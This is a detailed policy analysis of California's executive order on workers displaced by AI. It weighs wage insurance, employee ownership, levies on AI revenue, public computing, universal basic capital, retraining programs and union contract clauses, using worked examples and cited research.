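A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, randomly offered some displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment only slightly and barely reduced the use of unemployment benefits. Most of the money went to people who would probably have taken similar jobs without it.

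The American study is more recent, but it covers workers around 50, many of them from manufacturing. Office workers displaced by AI might respond differently, particularly if the jobs open to them are also exposed to AI. California could test this by randomly offering wage insurance to some people who receive layoff notices and comparing their earnings with the others' for several years. A trial with 500 people at the analyst's level of support would cost at most $10.4 million in supplements, compared with the $7.1 billion the state pays each year in unemployment benefits.

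## Giving workers a share of the gains from AI

Severance and wage insurance replace part of what a laid-off worker loses, but they give the worker no claim on what the company gains by doing the same work with fewer people. In the order, Newsom backs employee ownership most firmly by requiring GO-Biz to evaluate it. He also told the Government Operations Agency to present options for AI in the public interest, which he suggested might include reserved computing power and a share of AI companies' revenue. He promoted universal basic capital only in speeches and the press release.

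### Selling a company to its staff

An *employee stock ownership plan*, or ESOP, is a retirement plan that invests mainly in the employer's own shares. Suppose the owner of an accounting firm with 40 employees wants to retire. An appraiser values the firm at $6 million, and it makes $1.2 million a year before tax. The sale could work like this:

1. The firm sets up a trust for its employees, and a trustee negotiates the price on their behalf.
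2. The trust borrows $6 million, partly from a bank and partly from the owner, who accepts payment in installments. It then buys all the shares. The employees pay nothing.
3. Each year, the firm pays the trust enough to repay $600,000 of the loan plus interest. At 7% interest, the first payment is $1.02 million, which the firm can generally deduct from its taxable profit.
4. After each payment, the trust moves a tenth of the shares into employees' accounts, usually in proportion to their pay.
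5. When people retire or leave, the firm buys back their shares at the latest appraised value.

The accounts grow slowly at first because the debt reduces what the shares are worth. The table assumes that everyone earns the same, nobody leaves, and the business itself stays worth $6 million.

| After | Loan outstanding | Value of all shares | Portion in employees' accounts | Average account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
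| 1 year | $5.4 million | $0.6 million | 10% | $1,500 |
| 3 years | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | 30% | $13,500 |
| 5 years | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | 50% | $37,500 |
| 10 years | $0 | $6.0 million | 100% | $150,000 |

If the firm replaced 10 bookkeepers with software after three years, each would leave with about $13,500, or less if they hadn't worked there long enough to keep the whole account. The firm could often delay paying them until it had repaid the loan. The 30 people who stayed would get most of the gain from the software, so an ESOP shares AI's gains mainly with workers who keep their jobs.

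The other common structure is a *worker cooperative*. A draft of California's 2022 employee ownership law on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex describes it as a company owned by its members, who each have one vote in electing its governing body. At the accounting firm, each employee might pay $5,000 to join, for a total of $200,000, and lenders and the owner would finance the other $5.8 million. Members would share any profit left after the loan payments, usually according to hours worked. Cooperatives tend to suit smaller companies, partly because an ESOP typically costs more than $100,000 to set up.

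Worker cooperatives give workers much more control over AI than employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) do. In an accounting firm run as a cooperative, members elect the board that decides whether to buy AI bookkeeping software and what happens to the bookkeepers. In an ESOP, the trustee votes the shares on most questions, and employees of a private company usually vote only on major events such as a merger. An ESOP could therefore own the whole firm while the employees had no say over automation.

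### The hub that California never opened

In 2022, the Legislature unanimously passed the California Employee Ownership Act, which called for an Employee Ownership Hub inside GO-Biz's small-business office. The state never funded the law or set up the hub, according to *California Governor's Executive Order on AI Supports EO*, from the nonprofit National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO).

The current text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 12100.33* (2026), still requires the hub only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". The hub's manager could work with state agencies to reduce barriers to employee ownership. Paragraph 10 now assigns much of that work to GO-Biz without a manager or a budget.

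The hub would be cheap, at $500,000 a year for three years, according to its supporters' *Request for $1.5 million to fund the Employee Ownership Hub*. The original bill also included grants of up to $50,000 for companies to study whether selling to their staff would work, according to NCEO's *California Employee Ownership Program Not Funded*.

The state does spend a little on employee ownership elsewhere. The Employment Training Panel (2026), a state agency that funds job training, received 17 proposals and awarded about $1.44 million to three nonprofits that support cooperatives and employee ownership. The largest grant, $716,957, went to the Democracy at Work Institute. But the grants belong to a program aimed mainly at immigrants and people with limited English, so they probably won't reach many office workers displaced by AI.

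Paragraph 10 directs GO-Biz to look at what other states do. Colorado is the obvious place to start because it has passed eight laws on employee ownership since 2017, according to Project Equity, one of the three nonprofits that won a California grant. A New Jersey law gave the state's economic development authority new financing tools in September 2026, according to *New Jersey Enacts Comprehensive Employee Ownership Finance Legislation* (2026), a press release from Lafayette Square Institute, which helped design the law.

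California's local governments have also spent little on employee ownership. Project Equity found that they had invested just over $1 million in total, compared with more than $50 million by New York City, Chicago, Madison, Seattle and Saint Paul. Los Angeles County has since sought a contractor to assess whether local businesses could convert and to give them legal and accounting help through May 2028.

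GO-Biz could do more good with loan guarantees than with advice. The accounting firm's staff have no savings of their own and need to borrow $6 million, which many banks would refuse to lend. State law, as published on FindLaw, already lists several programs that help businesses get capital, including the Small Business Loan Guarantee Program. NCEO thinks companies converting to employee ownership might qualify for these programs. GO-Biz could determine whether they do and publish the answer.

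### Evidence on pay, jobs and wealth

In a 2017 report on workers aged 28 to 34, NCEO found that employee owners had 33% higher median wages, 92% higher median household wealth and 53% longer median tenure than other workers. These figures don't show how much of the difference employee ownership caused, because profitable, stable companies are more likely to offer shares, and people who plan to stay in a job are more likely to work for those companies.

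Kim and Ouimet's *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014) examined US public companies and found that plans holding less than 5% of a company's shares tended to benefit both employees and shareholders, at least in companies of moderate size. Larger plans had little effect on average, partly because some companies used shares to save cash on wages.

The case for employee ownership is stronger on job stability. *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (Kurtulus and Kruse, 2017) found that among publicly traded US companies between 1999 and 2011, those with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when unemployment rose. In Italy, Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) found that cooperatives had steadier employment than conventional companies, but their wages were about 14% lower and varied more. Cooperatives seem to spread a loss across everyone's pay, much as Work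 Sharing does.

This is useful in a recession, when customers eventually come back. It is less reassuring with AI, because members who vote to keep 10 unneeded bookkeepers may have to keep accepting lower pay. Members could also retrain the bookkeepers for other work, and they have more reason to do so than an outside shareholder. No good study yet shows which option they would choose.

### Who bears the risk, and who is left out

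The usual objection to employee ownership is that workers can lose their jobs and their savings at the same time. United Airlines employees gave up pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the company, and their shares became nearly worthless after it went bankrupt in 2002.

Supporters reply that most ESOP participants don't buy their shares, and that many also have an ordinary retirement plan. Federal rules also let people who are at least 55 and have 10 years in an ESOP move part of their account into other investments. This is a good answer when shares come on top of normal pay, but not in United's case. An analysis of the 2022 bill, prepared for the California State Assembly, similarly recommends that ownership "supplement, not supplant" fair wages, and that an independent trustee and a fair valuation protect the buyers.

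AI makes the risk harder to judge, because owning shares protects employees if their employer automates successfully but adds to their losses if AI destroys the employer's business. If the accounting firm automates its own bookkeeping, its profits should rise, and so should the value of its employees' shares. But if its clients start using AI to do their own books, the employees lose both their work and the value of their shares. Translators and customer service contractors face the same danger.

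Employee ownership also does nothing for people who have no employer whose shares they could own, such as freelancers, public employees and graduates looking for a first job. And much of the profit from AI may go to the companies that make it, whose shares an accounting firm's ESOP doesn't own. Supporters can fairly answer that one policy needn't help everyone, but these gaps are the main argument for looking at AI companies' revenue or a public fund.

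### A share of AI companies' revenue

The Government Operations Agency's options for AI in the public interest were due on October 15. The agency does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so the public cannot tell whether it recommended any program with a claim on revenue. It did not have to recommend one, because Newsom wrote that the options "may include" such programs.

These options are separate from the AI recommendations that Newsom released in Washington on November 18, which came from a different order he issued in September. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes proposals for independent safety testing and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's promise to move quickly applied to that safety legislation, not to sharing AI's profits.

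Even a successful revenue program under paragraph 9 might not pay workers anything, because the money would go toward beneficial uses of AI. If it paid for a hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, a laid-off claims analyst might benefit as a patient but would receive no income.

Under a voluntary program, companies could contribute cash, shares or free use of their models. The state could start such a program quickly, but the companies would choose what to give and could stop at any time. Free access to a model might also work as marketing, because the agencies and charities that used it might later pay to keep it.

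A mandatory program could amount to a state levy on AI companies, as the law firm Reed Smith points out. A new state tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature. Lawmakers would also have to decide which businesses count as AI companies, which is easy for a developer that sells access to a model but much harder for a search engine or a bank that uses AI in everything it does. A levy on revenue would apply even to companies that are losing money.

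In the order's preamble, Newsom cites a conservative estimate that the AI industry is worth about $375 billion a year worldwide. If customers in California account for 5% of that, or $18.75 billion, a 1% levy on those sales would raise about $190 million a year. That would pay for a substantial research program, but it comes to only about $6 for each of California's roughly 30 million adults.

AI companies could leave California to avoid the levy if it depended on where they had their headquarters. Basing it on sales to Californians would be better, because companies would then gain nothing by leaving. They could still pass part of the cost on to customers by raising prices, including to the small businesses that GO-Biz is supposed to help adopt AI.

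### Computing power for public research

Newsom included computing power because a handful of private companies control most of it, so projects with public benefits but little profit may never get enough. His order mentions "dedicated access" to it, which could mean renting or owning capacity.

California has planned a public cloud platform, CalCompute, under SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI models. A draft of SB 53 on LegiPlex calls for the platform to be fully owned, with staff to run it and train its users, and preferably housed within the University of California. The university could accept private donations for it, according to Counsel Stack. An unpaid consortium would design the platform and then dissolve. The CalCompute section takes effect only once the Legislature funds it.

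The same Government Operations Agency must send the CalCompute plan to legislators by January 1, 2027, 11 weeks after its options for the governor were due. State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, showed nothing filed as of August. If the agency submits the plan, it may be the first public sign of the agency's views on computing power.

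A project on this scale can be expensive. New York's Empire AI, which serves a group of universities, is a $400 million initiative, according to an opinion article in CalMatters (2025). Renting chips would be a cheaper way to begin. Reserving 1,000 advanced chips for a year would cost about $26 million, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. The state would avoid owning hardware that soon became outdated, but it would still depend on the companies whose dominance worries Newsom.

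The harder problem is deciding who gets to use it. Paragraph 9 refers to AI that meets "specified criteria for advancing the public good" but doesn't list them. Without clear criteria, a startup with a vaguely charitable project could take time from a university lab.

### Universal basic capital

Newsom is the best-known politician to support universal basic capital. In his Washington speech before the signing, he said, "We don't need charity. We need ownership." In June, he called for a "national public equity fund" that would own a large stake in the new economy, according to ABC News' *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California* (2026). The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, had been promoting the idea for years.

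Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a detailed version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would pay every adult citizen annually.

Unlike payments from a basic income, those from universal basic capital depend on what the assets earn. The Miami Herald describes it in terms of public wealth funds, but the state could instead give each person an account. A dividend from a fund that people can't sell feels much like a small basic income. If people can sell their shares, those short of money may do so immediately, as many Russians did with the privatization vouchers they received in 1992.

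Alaska has the closest existing model. It has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays residents an annual dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Jones and Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the dividend had not reduced overall employment. But California would need a fund of over $4 trillion to match Alaska's per person, since Alaska's holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people.

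The required fund size is the number of adults times the payment to each, divided by the rate of return. These figures assume 30 million adults and use returns after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value.

| Yearly payment per adult | Yearly cost | Fund needed at 4% | Fund needed at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3 billion | $75 billion | $50 billion |
| $1,000 | $30 billion | $750 billion | $500 billion |
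| $12,000 | $360 billion | $9 trillion | $6 trillion |

If California saved $10 billion a year and earned 4%, it would need about 35 years to build the $750 billion fund. The resulting $1,000 a year is less than the claims analyst used to earn in a week. Supporters can reply that AI may raise returns well above 4%, and that people would need the money if it did. That's possible, but a fund that invested heavily in AI companies would also lose the most if the AI boom ended in a crash.

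### Where the money could come from

California voters ruled out one source of funding in November 2026. They rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, mostly for health care, with 52% voting against it. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that they also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from creating new taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't override the ban.

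Newsom opposed Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, because "wealth is movable". He argued that only a national tax would stop rich people from moving to Texas or Florida. Proposition 40 partly addressed this because it would have taxed billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, even if they moved later. But billionaires who expected another tax could still have left, and California relies heavily on their income taxes. Even if Proposition 40 had raised the $100 billion its supporters hoped for, and the state had invested all of it at 4%, the returns would have paid each adult in California only about $130 a year.

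Neither a levy on AI sales nor an income tax would obviously fall under the new ban. In November, voters also indefinitely extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, with the money going to education. The state could also accept donated shares. It can't easily contribute from its ordinary budget because the Legislative Analyst's Office expects deficits.

California already has a small program that gives people capital. In the order's preamble, the Governor cites CalKIDS, a system of college and career savings accounts, as "universal access to capital" worth up to $1,500 for every child. Few children get that much, because the state automatically deposits $100 for a newborn and $500 for a low-income public school student, plus another $500 each if the student is in foster care or homeless. The state invests the money, so the accounts gain if AI raises share prices, but families can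 spend it only on education and training after high school.

At a 5% return after inflation, a newborn's $100 deposit would grow to about $240 in 18 years. Raising the deposit to $1,000 would cost roughly $360 million more a year, assuming 400,000 births, and give each child about $2,400 at 18. California could do this without building a new system. But the first children to benefit from a change in 2027 would turn 18 in 2045, and a parent who lost a job to AI in the meantime couldn't use the money for rent.

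## Retraining office workers

A public fund would take decades to grow, but someone who loses an office job usually needs another within months. Retraining can lead to better pay, though results vary widely between programs. People from AI-exposed occupations seem to gain most when they move into less exposed ones. The order directs agencies to review and plan retraining but doesn't fund any new training places.

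### From a layoff notice to a new job

Take one of the 40 customer service representatives whom a chatbot replaced in the earlier service-center example. She earns $1,000 a week, gets her notice on February 4, 2027, and loses her job on April 5. Most of the public help open to her comes from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 federal law that funds job centers and training through local workforce boards. The California Workforce Development Board's *WIOA Title I Eligibility Technical Assistance Guide* (2024) sets out the rules for eligibility and training. Her path would look like this:

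1. Local staff hold a rapid-response session at her workplace, if her employer has agreed to one.
2. She registers at a job center. Staff check her age and her right to work in the United States, and most men must also show that they registered for the military draft.
3. Staff decide whether she is a *dislocated worker*. She can apply as soon as she has a layoff notice, two months before her last day.
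4. An adviser interviews her about whether she needs training to find work at similar pay, whether she could complete the course, and whether it leads to jobs nearby or somewhere she would move.
5. She chooses a course from a state-approved list. The board can help with costs that other grants, including federal Pell Grants for lower-income students, don't cover.
6. She lives on unemployment benefits while she studies. EDD's California Training Benefits program lets people in approved courses stop looking for work without losing those benefits.
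7. The college or job center helps her find a job.

Her 26 weekly payments would run out around October 9. If she started a 14-week course on June 7, she would finish on September 10 and have four weeks of benefits left for her job search. If she first spent four months looking for similar work and started the course on August 9, she would finish five weeks after her last regular payment. EDD can extend benefits for people in training, but she would have to ask before her 16th payment, in late July.

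### Where people drop out

Many laid-off workers never start on this path. Small layoffs don't trigger a Cal-WARN notice, and an employer that owes one can decline to coordinate services. Even when local staff visit, the employer has a say in what they offer. San Joaquin County WorkNet's *Layoff Assistance* lists services that staff may arrange "as desired by the employer", including contact with similar employers. That contact won't help much if those employers are also adopting chatbots.

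Lack of money doesn't fully explain the gap. Local boards left $4.8 million unspent in 2024–25, or 24% of their funds for rapid response and preventing layoffs, according to *Beyond the WARN Notice*, a toolkit from the California Workforce Association, which represents the boards. The toolkit attributes the unspent money to boards' limited awareness of what they may spend it on.

Eligibility can be another obstacle. The representative qualifies easily because she is part of a "substantial layoff", which a board can define by Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 workers. Someone from a smaller layoff must usually be "unlikely to return" to the same industry or occupation, a phrase each board defines for itself. The state guide suggests evidence such as rejection letters, few local openings, or an official list of declining occupations. EDD also uses an automated system to identify claimants likely to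 exhaust their benefits, and an appointment under that system is sufficient proof.

Freelancers face a different test, which requires them to be out of work because of a natural disaster or general economic conditions in their community. Boards may count falling local demand for a type of self-employment as such a condition, so a sympathetic board could accept a self-employed translator who lost her clients to AI.

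People who qualify are not guaranteed training, because WIOA is not an entitlement and boards can run out of money. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million periods of participation in the federal system between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than 5% included formal training. That figure understates how often dislocated workers get training, because it includes people who came only for job-search help. In the two main programs for adults and dislocated workers, about 200,000 of 500,000 participants a year get a training voucher.

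The representative may find paying rent on $450 a week the hardest part of retraining, and she could reasonably leave a course for the first decent job offer. She may also struggle to choose a program, since Jacobs and Canedy cite research that counted more than 75,000 eligible programs nationwide, without comparable data on their results.

### Workforce Pell grants for short courses

In paragraph 3(d) of the order, Newsom singles out Workforce Pell, a federal grant that became available in July 2026 for courses too short for an ordinary Pell Grant. A course must last at least 8 weeks but less than 15 and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction, according to the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet*. The governor and the US education secretary must both approve a program. A course of just under 15 weeks would bring a grant of $4,310, according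 to Education Week (2026).

Entrinsik's *Workforce Pell Grant* (2026), a software vendor's guide, says people with bachelor's degrees can get the grant but those with graduate credentials can't, so it could suit office workers. But student aid normally depends on income from two years earlier, so the representative's old salary of $52,000 could leave her with little or no grant. A college can adjust the calculation for a job loss, but she would have to know to ask.

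Programs must meet two standards from the start. At least 70% of students must complete the course within one and a half times its normal length, and at least 70% must have a job 180 days after completion. If the second rate covers only people who finish, a program could pass even if only 49 of every 100 people who start it have a job.

A third test begins in 2030 and limits tuition to a program's "value-added earnings". The New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Simplified Rule* defines these as the median earnings of grant recipients who finish, minus 150% of the federal poverty line for one person, or roughly $24,000. If those recipients earn a median of $28,000, the program can charge about $4,000 before an adjustment for regional prices. That adjustment makes the test harder to pass in expensive parts of California.

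None of these tests depends on what students earned before. A program could pass all three and still place the representative in a job that pays little more than half her old salary. The Labor Agency's recommendations for connecting unemployed people with training, including through Workforce Pell, were due on November 17, but the agency does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. California could use them to set stricter standards, since the U.S. Department of Education lets governors and state workforce boards identify which career fields qualify.

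### A playbook and $16,665 per board

The order also required the Labor Agency to review existing training programs by October 15 and check that they target growing industries. EDD must write an AI playbook for helping dislocated workers from exposed occupations and show boards how they can use WIOA money for AI literacy. Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Boards could already spend money this way. In August 2025, the US Department of Labor encouraged them to use WIOA funds for AI literacy, according to the National Law Review's *US Department of Labor promotes AI literacy across the American workforce* (2025). The Labor Agency has launched AI-Ready California, a pilot program that awards small credentials in practical AI skills. This training may help office workers keep their jobs or compete for similar ones, but it won't qualify a customer service representative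 to work as a nurse.

A playbook could do more for office workers losing their jobs by fixing practical problems in the retraining process. It could include a shared definition of "unlikely to return" for boards to use in occupations where AI is reducing hiring, instructions for staff to enroll people during the notice period, and a reminder of the deadline for extended benefits.

In June 2026, the California Employment Development Department (EDD) chose the California Workforce Association to write a statewide AI strategy for the 45 local workforce boards. All $749,938 in funding comes from the US Department of Labor, although EDD's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers* describes it as a state investment. The total equals $16,665 per board, which would pay for training fewer than seven people in each board's area at the national average of about $2,500 per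 training voucher.

The comparison is slightly unfair because a good strategy could improve how boards spend their much larger regular budgets. Three boards will each receive $50,000 to help design the strategy, according to the California Workforce Association's *Co-design the Blueprint with us*, which leaves about $600,000 for everything else. Those boards will work on it for about 12 months. The association's *Blueprint Design Team · Charter* scheduled their first meeting for August 12, 2026, so the strategy probably won't be finished until mid-2027.

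The charter ties this "California AI Workforce Blueprint" to the order but doesn't call it the playbook. EDD might treat the two as the same document. If so, boards will have to wait until well into the next governor's term for its advice.

### Training before a layoff or a first job

The Employment Training Panel pays for training people who already have jobs, so it could help the service center retrain its representatives instead of replacing them. Most private employers fund the panel through a payroll tax of 0.1% on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, or at most $7 per worker a year. A company signs a contract, trains its staff, and receives a fixed amount per hour of training for each person who finishes and then keeps a job at a required wage, normally for 90 days.

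Suppose the rate is $25 an hour and the center gives 10 representatives 60 hours of training in handling disputes that the chatbot can't resolve. The panel pays $12,000 if eight of them meet the job and wage requirements, and nothing if all 10 lose their jobs the week after the course.

That rule protects the panel better than paying a course provider for attendance would, but 90 days is short, and some companies would have trained their staff without the panel's money. The order directs GO-Biz to work with the panel on AI adoption by businesses. It doesn't give the panel more money or require companies that receive training funds to promise to keep jobs.

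Local boards can also spend up to a fifth of their WIOA money for adults and dislocated workers on helping companies train their staff when layoffs look likely. Ventura County's board uses a financial stress score to find such companies. It helped 85 employers and counted 201 jobs as saved, according to the California Workforce Association, though some of those jobs would surely have survived without help. A stress score would also miss a profitable company that was replacing its staff with AI.

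In one of its few provisions aimed at new graduates, the order asks colleges to consider adding on-the-job training to two-year and four-year degrees. The University of California already has a two-year pilot, Degree Plus, which combines a bachelor's degree with a skills certificate and a paid internship.

Paragraph 3(c) requires the Labor Agency to identify and promote service placements for the long-term unemployed, including through California Volunteers, the state's service office. The agency must also explore expanding the California Service Corps. These programs have mostly attracted students and young adults. A placement could give a recent graduate a reference and some work experience, but a mid-career analyst would probably gain less from it and could rarely afford to live on a service stipend.

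### Does retraining raise earnings?

The strongest test of federally funded training had discouraging results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with roughly 35,000 adults and dislocated workers in 28 local areas, run under the law that preceded WIOA. According to *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023), the researchers randomly assigned people to receive basic services only, basic services plus more intensive help with a job search, or both of these plus training for those eligible.

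Over 30 months, intensive help raised earnings by an estimated 7% to 20% compared with basic services. Access to training funds added no detectable gain. But many people in the groups without those funds found training elsewhere, so the experiment measured the effect of offering the funds better than the effect of training.

Thirty months may also be too short. *Further Education During Unemployment* followed jobless people in Ohio who enrolled in colleges and other postsecondary schools. For about two years they earned less than similar people who hadn't enrolled, then about 6% more in the third and fourth years. The gains came mainly from people who changed industry, especially those who moved into health care.

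Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal trade program that offered wage insurance, also paid for retraining. Studies of the program disagree because they use different comparisons. Schochet and colleagues (2012) matched participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Four years later, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used differences in how often federal investigators approved applications. Workers whose groups won approval earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they were no longer earning more by the end of that period.

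Hyman's method is more convincing because it depends less on who chose to enroll. But approved workers also received unemployment benefits for longer, so training may not explain all of the gains. The gains also faded, and new skills could lose their value even faster if AI keeps improving.

Sector-based programs have the best results in randomized trials. They choose an industry with openings, design training with its employers, screen applicants and help graduates find jobs. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports on 2,564 people at four providers. The programs raised earnings by 14% on average in the second year, and by about a quarter at Per Scholas, which trained people for technology support jobs in New York.

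Year Up, which combines classes with a six-month internship, did even better in a trial of 2,544 people aged 18 to 24. Fein and Hamadyk (2018) found that it raised quarterly earnings by $1,895, or 53%, soon after the program ended. These trials enrolled mostly low-income people before generative AI became common. Year Up and Per Scholas prepared participants for some of the office and technology jobs that AI now threatens, so the programs' methods are a better guide for California than their choice of occupations.

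### What happens to AI-exposed workers

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for customer service representatives. The researchers started with 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 and selected 108,215 with full records. They matched each trainee with a similar person from an occupation similarly exposed to AI who received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter in 2010 dollars, a gain of about 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

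People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter in earnings, 29% less than the average for trainees from AI-exposed jobs. In a revised version of their study that adds data from 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that gains for trainees from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed work.

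These estimates are probably too optimistic for a representative laid off in 2027. The August 2025 analysis includes only people who had earnings in every quarter observed, although dropping that condition barely changed the result. It follows them for only three quarters after training. Matching can't account for motivation, and caseworkers may approve the people most likely to succeed. The largest gains also came when employers were short of workers. If AI reduces hiring across many office occupations at once, trainees will face more competition for jobs.

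Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic. They scored each participant on changes in pay and in how routine their work was, with half the weight on pay. Among people with enough data, 61% of trainees improved, compared with 58% of people who received no training. Of all participants, 45% returned to the same industry. The share who improved fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found that the benefits of training grew over roughly the same period. These findings could both be right, because outcomes can worsen for job seekers in general while the advantage of trainees over other job seekers grows.

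In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71% of apprentices improved, but their average pay score was the same as that of people who received no training and lower than that of people in ordinary occupational courses. The case for apprenticeships is therefore weaker than it looks from the 71% alone. The main advantage of an apprenticeship for a laid-off worker is that it pays wages from the first day.

Not everyone in a job exposed to AI needs retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on how well their workers could handle a job change. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 23.9 million were in occupations with above-median scores. The scores are only predictions of how workers might cope, but they support spending limited training money on clerical workers with few other options before lawyers or software engineers.

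### Choosing an occupation that AI is changing too

An occupation with plenty of openings today can still be the wrong one to train for. CityWatch's *The Typewriter Repair Class, AI and the Next Stage of Jobs* describes a San Francisco program that taught typewriter repair in the early 1980s, shortly before personal computers made it a poor career choice.

AI exposure scores are a reasonable first check. Data entry's very high potential score, for example, is a good reason for the representative to avoid it. But a low score doesn't make a job safe. Heavy truck drivers are in the tracker's low-exposure group, and truck driving was the most common job among trainees after they left the federal system, at 16.1%. The tracker's scores measure what language models can do, so they would not reflect the risk from self-driving trucks.

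A high score doesn't always rule an occupation out. Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers from 25% to 40% of occupations typically earn more after moving into more AI-intensive work. Legal workers, such as paralegals, ranked highest. A paralegal who learns to manage an AI document-review system may do better than one who starts again in an unrelated field.

Before enrolling, the representative should look at which parts of the job AI can't do. Medical assistants handle paperwork, which software could take over, but they also prepare patients and help with examinations. She should ask local employers how many beginners they hired in the past six months, because an occupation can employ many experienced people while hiring few new ones. Job postings can also show whether employers still ask for the skills a course teaches.

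How quickly the course would pay for itself also matters. Suppose that without training she would find a job at $850 a week after 16 weeks. With a free 14-week course, she would find one at $950 after 28 weeks. The extra 12 weeks would cost her $10,200 in wages, but she would receive $4,950 in unemployment benefits over 11 of them. Her net loss of $5,250 would take about a year to recover at $100 a week. If she also paid $4,000 in tuition, it would take almost two years. A longer recovery increases the risk that AI will change the new job before she has made up the loss.

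### Judging a program by its comparison group

A high placement rate may only mean that a program enrolled people who would have found work anyway. The table covers two hypothetical programs and compares the participants in each with similar people who didn't take the course.

| After one year | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollees with a job | 80% | 65% |
| Similar people with a job | 78% | 50% |
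| Weekly pay of employed enrollees | $900 | $800 |
| Weekly pay of similar employed people | $890 | $760 |
| Average earnings of all enrollees | $720 | $520 |
| Average earnings of all similar people | $694 | $380 |
| Weekly gain from the program | $26 | $140 |

The averages count people without jobs as earning nothing. Program B helps its students more than five times as much as Program A does, but with these placement rates only Program A would pass Workforce Pell's 70% test.

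Comparing people's pay before and after a course doesn't reliably show whether the course helped, because many enroll just after their earnings have collapsed. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 57% of people who enrolled while unemployed improved their pay, compared with 49% of those who enrolled after a layoff notice but before losing their jobs. The second group were still earning their full pay when they enrolled, so they needed to earn more afterward to count as improved. Enrolling early probably didn't hurt them.

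When a course has too many applicants, a lottery for places gives the fairest comparison. Where that isn't possible, EDD could use its wage records to match students with people in the same region who had similar earnings, occupations and layoff dates. It should count everyone who enrolled, including those who dropped out, and follow them for at least three years, since the Ohio students earned less than their peers for the first two. California will have to calculate completion and placement rates for Workforce Pell anyway, and publishing a comparison group's results beside them would give laid-off workers a much better basis for choosing a course.

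## Bargaining over AI and consulting the public

Retraining usually begins after an employer has decided which jobs to cut. A union can sometimes change that decision, or at least its terms, while the workers still have their jobs. Paragraph 4 of the order gave the Labor Agency until October 15 to review how collective bargaining deals with AI and what can be learned from unionized workplaces. The agency had to consult unions, employer groups and experts.

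In the order's preamble, the Governor wrote that existing contracts often provide for "consultation, consent, and compensation" when employers adopt new technology. It is harder to tell whether those provisions work. The agency does not appear to have published its review as of early December 2026.

The agency could have started with existing work on AI clauses in union contracts. In *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes several recent contracts that give workers some power over AI. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* collects clauses from different countries. But a clause that sounds good can change very little, so the agency would also have needed to find out what happened after the parties signed.

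### Casinos, film sets and ports

The Culinary Union represents housekeepers, cooks and other staff at Las Vegas casino resorts. Its 2018 contracts required up to six months' notice of technology that could affect jobs, and free training for employees whose work would change. In 2023 the union added severance pay. An employee whose job disappears because of technology or AI can try for another position at the company or leave with $2,000 for each year of service.

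A housekeeper who earns $1,000 a week and has worked at the resort for eight years would get $16,000, compared with $8,000 under New Jersey's mandatory severance formula. If the resort denied that technology had eliminated her job, the union could take the dispute to an arbitrator. There is little public evidence on how many casino workers have been paid or retrained under the clause.

Film and television actors bargained mainly over consent. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules on *digital replicas*, computer-generated copies of real performers. Under that contract, a studio that wanted to scan an actor on a production normally had to give 48 hours' notice, describe how it would use the replica and get the actor's agreement. If it then used the replica in a scene, it owed the actor pay for the days the actor would have needed to film it. The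 studio estimated the number of days itself and was required only to do so in good faith.

The contract protected actors least against *synthetic performers*, AI-generated characters that aren't copies of anyone, even though these came closest to replacing actors altogether. A studio didn't need any actor's consent to use one, because it wasn't copying an actor. It had to notify the union and bargain over what it would pay, but the union couldn't veto the use.

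Clauses like these also can't create work. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. The guild counted 42% fewer writing jobs in the next television season. The strike and streaming companies' spending cuts explain most of that drop, and no AI clause could have prevented it.

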